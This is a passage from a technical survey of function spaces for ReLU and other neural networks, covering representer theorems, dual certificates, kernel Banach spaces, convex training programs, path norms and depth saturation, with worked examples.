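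One can also remove surplus neurons from a finite network directly, as Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) do for a related problem in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*. If there are more than N neurons, their output vectors on the N data points are linearly dependent, so there are numbers cₖ, not all zero, with Σₖ cₖφₖ(xᵢ) = 0 at every data point. Changing each coefficient aₖ to aₖ + scₖ therefore leaves the predictions at the data points unchanged. As long as no coefficient changes sign, Σₖ|aₖ + scₖ| is a linear function of s, and at an optimum its slope must be zero. One can therefore vary s until some coefficient vanishes, and repeat until at most N neurons remain.

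### Hinges that move off to infinity

The existence step requires the output φ(xᵢ) to tend to zero as the neuron's parameters go to infinity. ReLU neurons with unrestricted offsets violate this condition, because (w·x − t)₊ grows without bound as t → −∞. Bounding the offsets avoids this. Bartolucci and colleagues instead multiply each neuron by a factor such as 1/(1 + t²). The network keeps its form, but its penalty becomes Σₖ |aₖ|(1 + tₖ²), which puts more weight on neurons whose hinges are farther from the origin.

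Parhi and Nowak penalise every hinge equally and leave an affine term v·x + c out of the penalty. Their representer theorem gives a solution with at most N − (d + 1) neurons plus the affine term, provided that no two different affine functions agree at all the data points. The bound is d + 1 below N because the affine term has d + 1 free coefficients. Bartolucci and colleagues object that Parhi and Nowak prove the integral formula only for rapidly decreasing measures and then extend it to other measures, for which the extension need not be an integral.

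Neither theorem shows that every solution is a finite network. Unser (2022), in *From Kernel Methods to Neural Networks*, proves that every extreme point of the solution set is a finite network, and extends the result to many other activation functions. For the ReLU, the solution includes the affine term, which Unser compares to the skip connections that carry the input past a layer unchanged in practical networks.

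N is also only an upper bound on the number of neurons needed to fit the data. Nakhleh and Nowak cite a construction by Bubeck and colleagues that fits N points in general position in d dimensions exactly with 4⌈N/d⌉ neurons. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, this is 40 neurons, whereas the bound from Parhi and Nowak's theorem is 899. The smaller network may need much larger weights, though.

### The dual problem

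The touching hyperplane has a normal vector with one entry uᵢ per data point. These entries, called multipliers, are the unknowns of the dual problem. For an exact fit of smallest norm, the dual problem is to

maximise Σᵢ uᵢyᵢ subject to |Σᵢ uᵢφ(xᵢ)| ≤ 1 for every neuron φ.

There are only N unknowns but infinitely many constraints. Let g(φ) = Σᵢ uᵢφ(xᵢ) be the weighted sum inside the bound. If f fits the data and μ represents f, then

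Σᵢ uᵢyᵢ = Σᵢ uᵢf(xᵢ) = ∫ g(φ) dμ(φ) ≤ total variation of μ.

Any multipliers that satisfy the constraints therefore give a lower bound on the objective value of every exact fit. If a fit attains this bound, the multipliers prove that it is optimal, and g is called a dual certificate.

Equality requires g = 1 wherever μ has positive mass and g = −1 wherever it has negative mass, so active neurons can lie only where |g| = 1. If the model includes an unpenalised affine term, u must also satisfy Σᵢuᵢ = 0 and Σᵢuᵢxᵢ = 0, so that the term contributes nothing to the sum.

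With the loss ½Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and penalty weight λ, the dual objective becomes Σᵢuᵢyᵢ − ½Σᵢuᵢ² and the bound becomes |g| ≤ λ. At the optimum, uᵢ is the residual yᵢ − f(xᵢ). *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) proves that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value for one hidden layer of sufficient width. This equality can fail for deeper networks. The residuals determine only which neurons may be active, and finding the coefficients takes a further calculation, whereas in a kernel method the residuals give the coefficients directly.

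### Three points and a unique solution

One example is fitting the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) with a network whose affine term is not penalised. The penalty is then ∫|f″|, the total change in slope. The function 1 − |x| fits the data and has a single kink, where the slope falls from 1 to −1, so its penalty is 2. As a network, it is 1 + x − 2(x)₊.

The multipliers (−1, 2, −1) prove that no other fit is cheaper. They sum to zero, and Σᵢuᵢxᵢ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so affine terms contribute nothing. For the neuron (x − t)₊,

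g(t) = −(−1 − t)₊ + 2(−t)₊ − (1 − t)₊.

This is an upside-down hat function, which is zero for |t| ≥ 1 and falls to −1 at t = 0. A left-facing neuron differs from the right-facing one with the same hinge by a straight line, so g takes the same value on both. The bound |g| ≤ 1 therefore holds for every neuron, and the dual value is 2 · 1 = 2, equal to the cost of 1 − |x|.

The certificate also shows that the solution is unique. The bound is tight only at t = 0, where g = −1, so every optimal function has a single downward kink at zero. Three points on the graph then determine the function.

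If we allow errors and use the squared loss above, the residuals are c(−1, 2, −1), where c is the smaller of λ and ⅓. For λ = 0.1, the predictions are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the kink shrinks from 2 to 1.4. For λ ≥ ⅓, the solution is the horizontal line at height ⅓, which is the best straight-line fit and has no active neurons.

### Four points and many solutions

The data (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) have slopes 0, 1 and 2 between neighbouring points. Joining the points with straight lines gives kinks of size 1 at x = 1 and x = 2, so the total kink size is 2. The function 2(x − 1.5)₊ also passes through all four points and has the same total kink size, but with a single kink at x = 1.5.

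The multipliers (1, −1, −1, 1) prove that both are optimal. They satisfy the two affine conditions and give a dual value of −1 + 3 = 2. The function g rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, stays at 1 until t = 2 and returns to 0 at t = 3. The bound is therefore tight on [1, 2], and kinks can lie anywhere in that interval. The optimal functions are exactly those that are zero up to x = 1 and whose upward kinks lie between 1 and 2, have total size 2 and have their centre of mass at 1.5. One of them equals (x − 1)² between 1 and 2 and continues with slope 2, so it is not a finite network.

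This data set illustrates how surplus neurons can be removed. The average of the one-kink and two-kink solutions has kinks of size ½, 1 and ½ at 1, 1.5 and 2. Adding s, −2s and s to these sizes does not change the function's values at the data points. Setting s = ½ removes the middle kink, and setting s = −½ removes the outer two. Both resulting solutions satisfy Parhi and Nowak's bound of 4 − 2 = 2 neurons.

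For general one-dimensional data, g is piecewise linear in t, with corners only at the data points. It is therefore tight either at isolated data points or along whole intervals between neighbouring ones. According to *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (2020), a single certificate is enough to check every exact fit, which is optimal if and only if its upward kinks lie where g = 1 and its downward kinks where g = −1. If some certificate has no tight intervals, the solution is unique and has at most N − 2 kinks, all at interior data points.

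Where the solution is not unique, a small change to the penalty can decide between the candidates. One option is to include the biases in weight decay. A kink at t then costs √(1 + t²) times its size, and *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) reports a proof by Boursier and Flammarion that the minimiser is unique. Nakhleh and Nowak replace the sum of absolute coefficients by Σₖ|aₖ|ᵖ with p < 1, and show that for suitable p the minimisers are the exact fits with the fewest neurons. This penalty is not convex, so the duality argument above does not apply to it. For the four points, both changes favour the single kink:

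| penalty | one kink at 1.5 | kinks at 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ∫\|f″\| | 2 | 2 |
| biases included | 3.61 | 3.65 |
| Σₖ\|aₖ\|ᵖ with p = ½ | 1.41 | 2 |

Training one network on several tasks at once has the opposite effect. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) considers networks with one input and several outputs that share their neurons. Except in special cases, the solution is unique and joins neighbouring data points with straight lines, so here it has kinks at 1 and 2. On the range of the data, it equals the solution of a kernel method, which is not generally true of a network trained on one task.

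### Reproducing kernel Banach spaces

The argument from measures to finite networks uses little that is specific to the ReLU. Bartolucci and colleagues state it for reproducing kernel Banach spaces (RKBSs). They construct such a space from a Banach space of parameters μ and a feature map Φ, which assigns to each input x a continuous linear functional on the parameters. The functions and their norm are

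f(x) = ⟨Φ(x), μ⟩ and ‖f‖ = the infimum of ‖μ‖ over all μ that give f.

The inequality that defines an RKBS follows because |f(x)| ≤ ‖Φ(x)‖‖μ‖ for every μ that represents f. Every RKBS arises this way. For networks, μ is a measure on neurons, and Φ(x) integrates the neurons' outputs at x against μ.

The representer theorem has a simpler proof in a Hilbert space. There, any function splits into a part built from the kernel at the data points and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is zero at every data point and can only increase the norm, so the best fit does not contain it. This proof does not carry over to a space of measures, which has no perpendicular directions. One can still split off the measures whose functions vanish at the data, but adding such a measure may reduce the total variation.

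The kernel theorem therefore leaves only N coefficients to find, whereas the network theorem limits the number of neurons but does not give their weights. This difference comes from the norm, not the neurons. Bartolucci and colleagues note that if the building blocks are Gaussian kernels and the penalty is the total variation, there is still a solution with at most N terms, but the kernels' centres need not be data points. Rosasco's summary is that the network theorem shows finite networks are optimal but offers no computational insight.

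*Duality for Neural Networks through Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Spek, Heeringa and colleagues, 2022) describes another link to kernel methods. Dividing |μ| by its total mass turns a measure μ into a distribution of neurons. Relative to this distribution, the coefficients all have the same absolute value, so their average size equals their root-mean-square size, which is the norm of a kernel method with fixed neurons. The variation space is therefore a union of RKHSs, one for each distribution of neurons, and a function's variation norm is the smallest of its norms in these spaces. Minimising the variation norm amounts to choosing a kernel and fitting with it at the same time.

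### Exchanging data and neurons

In the three-point example, f is a sum of neurons, evaluated at an input x. The certificate g is a sum over data points, evaluated at a neuron with offset t. Both use the same table of numbers φ(x, w), the output at input x of the neuron with parameters w. Spek and colleagues build a pair of function spaces from this symmetry:

f(x) = ∫ φ(x, w) dμ(w), with the least total variation of μ as its norm,

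g(w) = ∫ φ(x, w) dρ(x), with the largest value of |g| as its norm.

Here ρ is a signed measure on the inputs. With multipliers uᵢ as its masses at the data points, g is exactly the function in the dual problem, and the constraint says that its norm is at most 1. The pairing

⟨f, g⟩ = ∫∫ φ(x, w) dμ(w) dρ(x)

never exceeds ‖f‖‖g‖ in absolute value, which is the lower bound from the dual problem in general form. Spek and colleagues prove that the space of functions f is the dual of the space of functions g. The converse does not hold, because the space of continuous functions is not the dual of the space of measures.

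The function φ also acts as a reproducing kernel for both spaces. Pairing f with φ(x, ·) gives f(x), and pairing g with φ(·, w) gives g(w). Rosasco states in lecture slides that an RKBS has no kernel and therefore no dual view, but the disagreement is mostly about the word "kernel". Rosasco means a symmetric, positive definite function of two inputs, which these spaces lack in general. The kernel of Spek and colleagues takes one input and one neuron, so symmetry is not defined for it.

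The pairing does not make training easy. According to Spek and colleagues, reducing the problem to finitely many unknowns requires a non-convex search for neurons.

Dummer, Heeringa and Iglesias (2025), in *Vector-Valued Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Neural Networks and Operators*, extend the theory to networks whose output is a vector or a function. The measure on neurons takes values in the output space, so each neuron carries a vector instead of a number. They prove that every RKBS of this kind belongs to a pair with a reproducing kernel. Earlier kernel constructions for vector outputs required both arguments of the kernel to come from the same set. This excluded networks, because one argument of their kernel is an input and the other is a neuron.

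The extension covers two architectures for learning operators, which are maps from functions to functions. A DeepONet combines one network that processes the input function with another that processes the location where the output is evaluated. A hypernetwork produces the weights of a second network. Dummer and colleagues prove representer theorems for both, so optimising over the infinite-dimensional space has solutions with these architectures.

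### Finite convex programs

Pilanci and Ergen avoid the search for neurons by listing every activation pattern that a ReLU neuron can have on the training data. A neuron's activation pattern is the set of data points at which it is on. They include the bias by adding a coordinate equal to 1 to every input, so weight decay applies to the bias as well as the other weights.

The inputs −1, 0 and 1 allow six activation patterns. A right-facing neuron can be on at {1}, {0, 1} or all three points, a left-facing one at {−1} or {−1, 0}, and a neuron can also be off everywhere. Among neurons with the same pattern, the outputs on the data depend linearly on the incoming weights. If two of them have outgoing weights of the same sign, they can be rescaled to have equal outgoing weights and then merged by adding their incoming weights. This leaves the outputs on the data unchanged and, by the triangle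 inequality, does not increase the weight penalty. Each pattern therefore needs at most two neurons, one for each sign of the outgoing weight.

This gives a convex problem with finitely many unknowns. Let X be the matrix with the data points as rows, P the number of patterns, and Dⱼ the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each data point at which pattern j is on. Pilanci and Ergen minimise

½‖Σⱼ DⱼX(vⱼ − wⱼ) − y‖² + λ Σⱼ (‖vⱼ‖ + ‖wⱼ‖), j = 1, …, P,

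over vectors vⱼ and wⱼ that produce pattern j on the data, which is a set of linear inequalities. They prove that the minimum equals that of the original training problem with weight decay, provided that the network is wide enough to hold an optimal solution. Each nonzero vⱼ becomes a neuron with incoming weights vⱼ/√‖vⱼ‖ and outgoing weight √‖vⱼ‖, balanced as weight decay requires. Each nonzero wⱼ becomes a neuron with a negative outgoing weight.

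To prove this, they split the dual problem's infinitely many constraints by activation pattern, express each group using finitely many convex constraints, and take the dual again. In one dimension, *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) describes a simpler reduction from earlier work on two-class problems with the hinge loss. That work showed that some optimum uses only neurons aligned with the data points, which leaves a finite problem with a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients.

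The difficulty is the number of patterns. If X has rank r, then

P ≤ 2 Σₖ C(N − 1, k), k = 0, …, r − 1,

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1, and equality holds for data in general position. A hundred points of rank 2 have 200 patterns, while a hundred points of rank 10 have about 4 × 10¹². Pilanci and Ergen bound the computing time by a multiple of

d³r³(N/r)³ʳ.

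For fixed rank r, the time bound is polynomial in N, whereas the exhaustive search that Pilanci and Ergen compare it with takes time exponential in the width. The degree is 3r, so the bound grows like N⁶ for rank 2 and N³⁰ for rank 10. When the rank equals d, the time is exponential in d, and they cite a hardness result according to which no algorithm can avoid this unless P = NP. They point out that convolutional filters often have only 3 × 3 weights, which limits the rank to 9, but the degree is then still 27.

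In small experiments, solving the exact program shows how far ordinary training can fall short of the optimum. Pilanci and Ergen fitted five one-dimensional points with networks of width 8, 15 and 50, running stochastic gradient descent ten times at each width. At small width, runs got stuck in local minima, and the share that reached the optimum grew with width. By the representer theorem, five neurons are enough to attain the optimum here, but gradient descent may not find them.

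For larger problems, the program uses only a sample of the patterns. On 106 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, with d = 100, the full program could involve about 8 × 10³¹ patterns. Using the patterns of a trained network plus random ones gave a test accuracy of 66.8%, compared with 62.75% for gradient descent, but this version depends on gradient descent for some of its patterns. Using only the patterns of the untrained network still gave a lower training objective than gradient descent, 0.0032 against 0.0042, but test accuracy fell to 60.15%.

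## Deep function spaces built layer by layer

A neuron in the first hidden layer of a ReLU network applies the ReLU to an affine function of the input, and a neuron in a later layer applies it to a function that earlier layers have computed. One can therefore build function spaces for deep networks layer by layer, using the functions in one space as inputs to the neurons of the next. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach Spaces Associated with Multi-Layer ReLU Networks*, built such spaces for the ReLU, and Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, extended the construction to most activation functions in current use. The construction gives a true norm at every depth, but for functions of one variable this norm hardly depends on the depth.

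### The recursion

Fix a closed and bounded region, and let B₁ be the set of affine functions w·x + b on it with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 1. To get from B_(L−1) to B_L, take all finite sums

Σₖ vₖ(gₖ)₊ with every gₖ in B_(L−1) and Σₖ |vₖ| ≤ 1,

and add their uniform limits. In other words, B_L is the closed convex hull of the functions (g)₊ and their negatives. The depth-L norm of f is the factor by which B_L must grow to reach f.

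For L = 2 this is the variation norm again, apart from the constraints on the first layer's weights and biases. Constants now count toward the norm, and the constant 1, which equals (0·x + 1)₊, has norm at most 1. For larger L, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that taking limits once, after the last step, gives the same set as taking them at every layer, which the definition seems to require. Every function in B_L is therefore a uniform limit of finite networks of depth L.

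### The path norm of a small network

Consider a network on the interval [−1, 1] with two neurons in each of two hidden layers:

h₁ = (2x)₊, h₂ = (x − ½)₊,

g₁ = (3h₁ − 4h₂)₊, g₂ = (h₁ + h₂)₊,

f = 2g₁ − g₂.

The size of a first-layer neuron is the larger of its weight and its bias in absolute value, so h₁ has size 2 and h₂ has size 1. The path norm multiplies this size by the absolute weights along each route to the output and adds up the results:

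| route | product |
|---|---|
| h₁ → g₁ → f | 2 · 3 · 2 = 12 |
| h₂ → g₁ → f | 1 · 4 · 2 = 8 |
| h₁ → g₂ → f | 2 · 1 · 1 = 2 |
| h₂ → g₂ → f | 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 |
| total | 23 |

The depth-3 norm of f is at most 23. We can show this by moving the size of each neuron's input into its outgoing weight. The input to g₁ is 3h₁ − 4h₂, whose depth-2 norm is at most 3 · 2 + 4 · 1 = 10. Dividing it by 10 gives a function in B₂, and we can move the factor of 10 outside the ReLU. We can likewise take a factor of 3 out of g₂. The outgoing weights become 20 and −3, whose absolute values sum to 23. The same argument works at any depth, so the depth-L norm never exceeds the path norm.

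It can be much smaller. Both inputs to the second hidden layer are nonnegative here, so the second ReLU has no effect and f = 10(x)₊ − 9(x − ½)₊. This network with one hidden layer has path norm 19, and no other network with one hidden layer has a smaller one, because the slope of f changes by 10 and then by 9. With two hidden layers, there is a cheaper way to write f:

f = (x + 4.5 − 9(½ − x)₊)₊.

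The function inside the outer ReLU is 10x for negative x, so the ReLU sets it to zero there. This produces the kink at x = 0 without a separate neuron. Since x + 4.5 = 2.75(x + 1)₊ + 1.75(1 − x)₊ on the interval, the path norm is 2.75 + 1.75 + 9 = 13.5.

The path norm is thus a property of the weights. A function's norm is the smallest path norm that lets networks of the given depth compute the function or approximate it arbitrarily closely. E and Wojtowytsch call the sum over routes a "path-norm proxy" and use "path norm" for the function's norm.

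### Networks as trees

E and Wojtowytsch arrived at these spaces by rewriting networks as trees. In the example, h₁ and h₂ each feed both g₁ and g₂. In the corresponding tree, g₁ and g₂ each have their own copies of h₁ and h₂, so the first hidden layer has four neurons. The tree computes the same function and has the same four routes and the same path norm of 23. Conversely, a tree is a network in which many weights are zero. If the width is unlimited, networks and trees therefore compute the same functions with the same path norms.

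The advantage of trees is that the neurons of a layer no longer share anything. The input to each neuron can be any function from the previous space, regardless of the others. A sum over neurons then generalises to an integral over functions,

f(x) = ∫ (g(x))₊ dμ(g),

where μ is a signed measure on the unit ball of the previous space. The norm of f is the least total variation of any such μ.

A measure on an infinite-dimensional ball is difficult to handle unless the ball is compact. E and Wojtowytsch assume that the previous space's norm controls the values and slopes of its functions, and that its unit ball is closed under uniform limits. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, every sequence in the ball then has a uniformly convergent subsequence, so the ball is compact. They prove that the new space is a Banach space and satisfies the same two assumptions, so the next layer can be built in the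 same way.

Starting from affine functions, one step gives the space for one hidden layer. Starting from the space of all Lipschitz functions, those with bounded slope, one step gives the same space back, because every Lipschitz function g equals (g)₊ − (−g)₊. The old and new norms agree up to a factor of 2. The spaces of deep networks lie between these two cases.

For the ReLU, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the integral and convex-hull definitions give the same space and norm, up to the normalisation of the first layer. In that layer, E and Wojtowytsch limit the sum of the absolute values of each neuron's weights and bias, which changes the norm by at most a factor that depends on the dimension.

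These spaces contain the limits of finite networks and nothing else. If networks with path norms of at most M converge to f, then E and Wojtowytsch show that f has norm at most M, however fast the widths grow. Conversely, they approximate any f in the space by repeating Maurey's sampling argument at every layer. They draw m functions g from the measure that represents f, approximate each by a network of its own, and continue down to the affine functions. With H hidden layers on a region of radius R, the root-mean-square error is at most

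H(2 + R)‖f‖/√m,

and the path norm of the approximating network is no larger than the norm of f.

The widths, counted from the output back to the input, are m, m², …, mᴴ. With m = 100, a network with two hidden layers has widths of 100 and 10,000 neurons. For a network with M weights, the error is of order M^(−1/2) with one hidden layer, M^(−1/6) with two and M^(−1/10) with three. The exponents do not depend on the input dimension, but they worsen so quickly with depth that E and Wojtowytsch speak of a "curse of depth". This is partly because M includes all the zero weights that turn a tree into a network. E and Wojtowytsch did not know whether a better construction exists.

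Trees are a tool for approximation theory and do not describe training. A gradient step on a shared weight changes all its copies together, whereas in a tree the copies could come to take different values.

### Why this is a norm

Two functions can be added by placing their networks side by side and summing the outputs. The routes through the combined network are those of the two parts, so its path norm is the sum of theirs, which gives the triangle inequality. The combined network is as wide as both parts together, so this argument needs unlimited width. Multiplying the output weights by c multiplies the path norm by |c|. The norm also bounds the function's values, so only the zero function has norm zero.

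The path norm also scales correctly when the weights in all layers grow together. Doubling every weight in a depth-3 network without biases multiplies its function by 8. The path norm also grows by a factor of 8, because each path contributes a product of three weights. The sum of squared weights grows only by a factor of 4, so it cannot be a norm on functions at this depth.

### GELU and other activation functions

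The recursion relies on (10g)₊ = 10(g)₊, which lets us take each neuron's input function from the unit ball and move its size into the outgoing weight. Most newer activation functions do not satisfy this identity. The GELU, for example, is tΦ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Its graph looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and multiplying the input by 10 makes the corner sharper.

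E and Wojtowytsch saw the difficulty this causes. If the inputs must come from the unit ball, the space leaves out functions with sharp corners that real networks can compute, but if the inputs can have any size, the measure must be defined on an entire infinite-dimensional space, where compactness fails. In December 2020, *Some observations on high-dimensional partial differential equations with Barron data* still described the theory for several hidden layers as available only for the ReLU.

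Nakhleh and Nowak solve this by treating the scale s as an additional parameter of each neuron. They replace the activation function σ by the family

σₛ(t) = σ(st)/s, for all s > 0,

and take the convex hull of all functions σₛ(g) with g in the previous ball. For the GELU, σₛ(t) = tΦ(st). Every member of this family has the same maximum slope, about 1.13, but the corner becomes sharper as s grows. At t = −0.1, where the ReLU is zero, the value is −0.046 for s = 1, −0.016 for s = 10 and practically zero for s = 100. A neuron vσ(sg) equals vs · σₛ(g), so it costs |v|s. The path norm therefore bounds the function's norm as before, and no network is excluded.

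Because the balls are closed, they also contain the limits of this family. The GELU family approaches the ReLU as s grows and the straight line t/2 as s shrinks, so the GELU ball at each depth contains the ReLU ball. Conversely, a GELU is a continuous mixture of ReLUs whose total mass is the integral of |σ″|, about 1.516. Replacing GELUs with ReLUs can multiply the norm by about this factor at every layer. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that the two spaces contain the same functions at every depth. The ReLU norm is at most of order 1.516ᴸ times the GELU norm, where 1.516ᴸ is about 64 for L = 10.

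They prove the same kind of equivalence for nine other activation functions. For the softplus log(1 + eᵗ), shifted to be zero at t = 0, the total mass is 1 and the bound grows only linearly with depth. The result does not cover tanh because tanh is bounded, so tanh(st)/s tends to zero as s grows instead of approaching a ReLU. The construction still gives tanh networks their own function spaces.

### Finite networks as solutions

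A fitting problem over one of these spaces has a solution that is a finite network, as with one hidden layer. Nakhleh and Nowak consider N data points and minimise the loss plus λ times the depth-L norm. The loss must be nonnegative and, for instance, continuous in the prediction, but it need not be convex. They prove that some solution is a network of depth L whose hidden layers have widths

K_ℓ ≤ N^(L−ℓ), ℓ = 1, …, L − 1.

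For N = 10 and L = 4, the bounds are 1,000, 100 and 10 neurons. With an activation function such as the GELU, some neurons of the solution may instead use one of the limiting shapes, a ReLU or a straight line.

The proof starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards. The unknown there is a measure on B_(L−1), and the argument for one hidden layer shows that N functions g₁, …, g_N are enough. Only their values at the N data points matter, so each gᵢ can be replaced by the function of smallest norm with the same values, which is again a combination of at most N neurons. Since there are N functions with at most N neurons each, the layer before has up to N² neurons, and so on.

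This bound is loose because the proof builds a tree in which every neuron has its own subnetwork, even where several neurons could share one. For ten data points, the theorem allows 1,110 hidden neurons, while ten are enough for an optimal network with one hidden layer. The norm does little to reduce the number of neurons. After rescaling, it limits the sum of absolute weights entering each hidden neuron, which favours neurons with few inputs but does not push whole neurons to zero. Other deep spaces have smaller width bounds and penalties that do push whole neurons to zero. Whether the bound N^(L−ℓ) can be improved is an open question.

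### Depth saturation with one input

The sets B_L grow with L. The ReLU does not change a function that is already nonnegative, so every building block (g)₊ is available at the next depth at no extra cost. Nakhleh and Nowak show that with one input, this growth is very limited. For ReLU networks on [−1, 1],

B₂ ⊂ B_L ⊂ 2B₂ for every L ≥ 2.

A function's norm with one hidden layer is therefore at most twice its norm at any other depth. They call this depth saturation.

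The proof tracks how the ReLU changes a function's slope. With one hidden layer, the norm of f is at least ∫|f″|, the total change in slope. It is at most ∫|f″| + max(|u|, |v|), where ux + v is the straight line that f follows at the left end of the interval.

Applying the ReLU to f replaces its negative stretches by zero and can create new kinks at their ends. Suppose f enters a negative stretch with slope −3 and leaves it with slope 2. Its slope must change by at least 5 in between. After the ReLU, the slope jumps from −3 to 0 and later from 0 to 2, a total change of 5. Replacing a negative stretch inside the interval by zero therefore never increases the total change in slope.

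A negative stretch that reaches the end of the interval can increase it. The line x has no change in slope, but (x)₊ has a kink of size 1. Nakhleh and Nowak therefore add the costs of the lines at both ends:

I(f) = ∫|f″| + max(|u₋|, |v₋|) + max(|u₊|, |v₊|),

where f follows u₋x + v₋ at the left end and u₊x + v₊ at the right. When the ReLU flattens f near an end, the new kink is no larger than the end term and the slope changes that disappear. Hence I((f)₊) ≤ I(f). The convex combinations and limits in the recursion cannot push I above its previous maximum either. For the lines in B₁, I is at most 1 + 1 = 2, so it is at most 2 on every B_L. Since I(f) is at least the norm of f with one hidden layer, B_L lies inside 2B₂.

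No constant below 2 would work. For α between 0 and ¼, the function

α(x + ½)₊ − (1 − α)(x − ½)₊

has norm 1 with one hidden layer. It rises gently, then falls steeply and crosses zero before x = 1. Its positive part has an additional kink of size 1 − 2α at the crossing, so the total change in slope is 2 − 2α. With α = 0.01, this positive part costs 1.98 with one hidden layer and at most 1 with two.

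The function f from the small network lies between the extremes. Its norm is 19 with one hidden layer and at most 13.5 with two, and by the theorem it is at least 9.5 at any depth.

Nakhleh and Nowak conjecture that with one input the balls stop growing at depth 3. To prove this, it would be enough to show that the positive part of every function in B₃ is also in B₃, because a ball that does not grow at one step never grows again.

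### The sawtooth

Depth saturation seems to contradict a standard example of the power of depth, which Telgarsky studied in 2016. The tent map

T(x) = 2(x)₊ − 4(x − ½)₊ + 2(x − 1)₊

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it k times gives a sawtooth with 2ᵏ straight pieces on [0, 1]. Each application needs one more hidden layer of three neurons, so the number of neurons grows linearly in k. A network with one hidden layer needs a neuron for every kink, and the number of kinks grows exponentially.

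The norm grows exponentially at every depth. The pieces have slopes 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ, so the slope changes by 2ᵏ⁺¹ at each of the 2ᵏ − 1 kinks between 0 and 1. The total is

(2ᵏ − 1) · 2ᵏ⁺¹,

which is 1,984 for k = 5. On [−1, 1], the kink at x = 0 adds another 2ᵏ, which brings the norm with one hidden layer to 2,016. By depth saturation, no network of any depth or width can compute this sawtooth with a path norm below 1,008.

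The usual deep network does not come close to this limit. On [−1, 1] the term 2(x − 1)₊ is always zero, so two neurons per hidden layer are enough. If one tent has path norm p, feeding it into the next gives 2p + 4(p + ½) = 6p + 2, where the ½ is the cost of the bias. Starting from 6, the path norm grows as follows:

| k | pieces on [0, 1] | change in slope between 0 and 1 | path norm, one hidden layer | path norm, k hidden layers |
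|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| 3 | 8 | 112 | 120 | 230 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,984 | 2,016 | 8,294 |

For k = 5, the deep network has ten hidden neurons and the shallow one has 32, but the path norm of the deep network is about four times as large. This does not contradict Telgarsky's result, which concerns the number of neurons. A network with few neurons can still have a very large norm because moderate weights are multiplied across layers.

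The oscillations also depend on this amplification. Nakhleh and Nowak multiply the tent T by a factor a ≤ ½. The output never exceeds ½, so every input to the next scaled tent lies on its rising half, where it is multiplied by 2a. The k-fold composition is therefore a(2a)ᵏ⁻¹T, which still has only one peak. The scaled tent belongs to the unit ball B₂ when a = 1/6, and composing five copies of T/6 gives T/486.

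### Several inputs

A deep network restricted to a straight line is a deep network with one input, so saturation limits how quickly a function can oscillate along any line, whatever the input dimension. On the unit ball in d dimensions, Nakhleh and Nowak show that the slope of a function in B_L changes by at most 2 in total along any line through the centre, at any depth.

The wave cos(πnx₁) completes n oscillations between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1. Its slope changes by a total of 4πn² along the first axis, so its path norm is at least 2πn² at every depth. For n = 10 this lower bound is 628, while the norm with one hidden layer is at most 1,258, so additional layers can at most halve the norm. Many results on the benefits of depth also use rapidly oscillating functions, but they measure network size by the number of neurons.

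With two or more inputs, depth adds new functions, and they need not oscillate. On a disc of radius 2, the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has infinite norm with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers its path norm is 5, because each absolute value takes two neurons that contribute 1 each, and the constant contributes 1. The distance from x to the unit circle, |‖x‖ − 1|, is also outside the space for one hidden layer, because its crease is curved. But ‖x‖ − 1 is in that space, with norm at most π + 1. Taking the absolute value requires two more neurons, so the depth-3 norm is at most 2(π + 1), or about 8.3.

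E and Wojtowytsch prove more generally that compositions of functions from these spaces belong to the space whose number of hidden layers is the sum of theirs. With two hidden layers, one therefore gets the maximum of any two functions from the space for one hidden layer, and also their product, because

f₁f₂ = ¼[(f₁ + f₂)² − (f₁ − f₂)²]

and one hidden layer can represent squaring on a bounded interval. The product (x₁)₊(x₂)₊, for example, is new at depth 3. Its slope in the x₁ direction jumps by x₂ along the upper half of the vertical axis, whereas a function of finite variation norm must have the same jump at almost every point of the axis.

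Even so, the deep spaces remain small compared with the space of all Lipschitz functions. E and Wojtowytsch show that for any dimension d ≥ 3 and any depth, there is a function on the unit cube with slope at most 1 whose approximation error cannot fall faster than about t^(−2/(d−2)), where t is the largest norm allowed. In ten dimensions this is t^(−1/4), and halving the error at that rate takes about 16 times the norm.

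Beyond such examples, little is known about which functions the second hidden layer adds. Nakhleh and Nowak list an exact description of the depth-3 space as an open problem. Nobody has found a function that belongs to a deeper space but not to the depth-3 space, or proved that none exists.

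## Deep function spaces built by composing shallow ones

A deep network can also be divided into blocks, each with one hidden layer and several outputs, where the output vector of each block is the input of the next. Each block has a norm of the kind already described for one hidden layer, and the sum of these norms can serve as the penalty for the whole network. This penalty is defined on the list of blocks, not on the function they compute together. *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?* (Parhi and Nowak, 2021) proved a representer theorem for this construction, and Parhi and Nowak published a revised version in 2026.

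### Blocks with several outputs

A block with d outputs computes

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ(wₖ·x − bₖ)₊ + Cx + c,

where vₖ is now a vector of d outgoing weights. The matrix C and the vector c form an affine term, a skip connection from the block's inputs to its outputs. The measure that describes the block assigns a vector to each neuron instead of a number, and its total variation adds up the lengths of these vectors. For a finite block in which no two neurons share a hinge, the seminorm is

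|f|_R = Σₖ ‖vₖ‖‖wₖ‖,

which again ignores the affine term. Both lengths are Euclidean, so this is again the weight decay penalty of balanced neurons.

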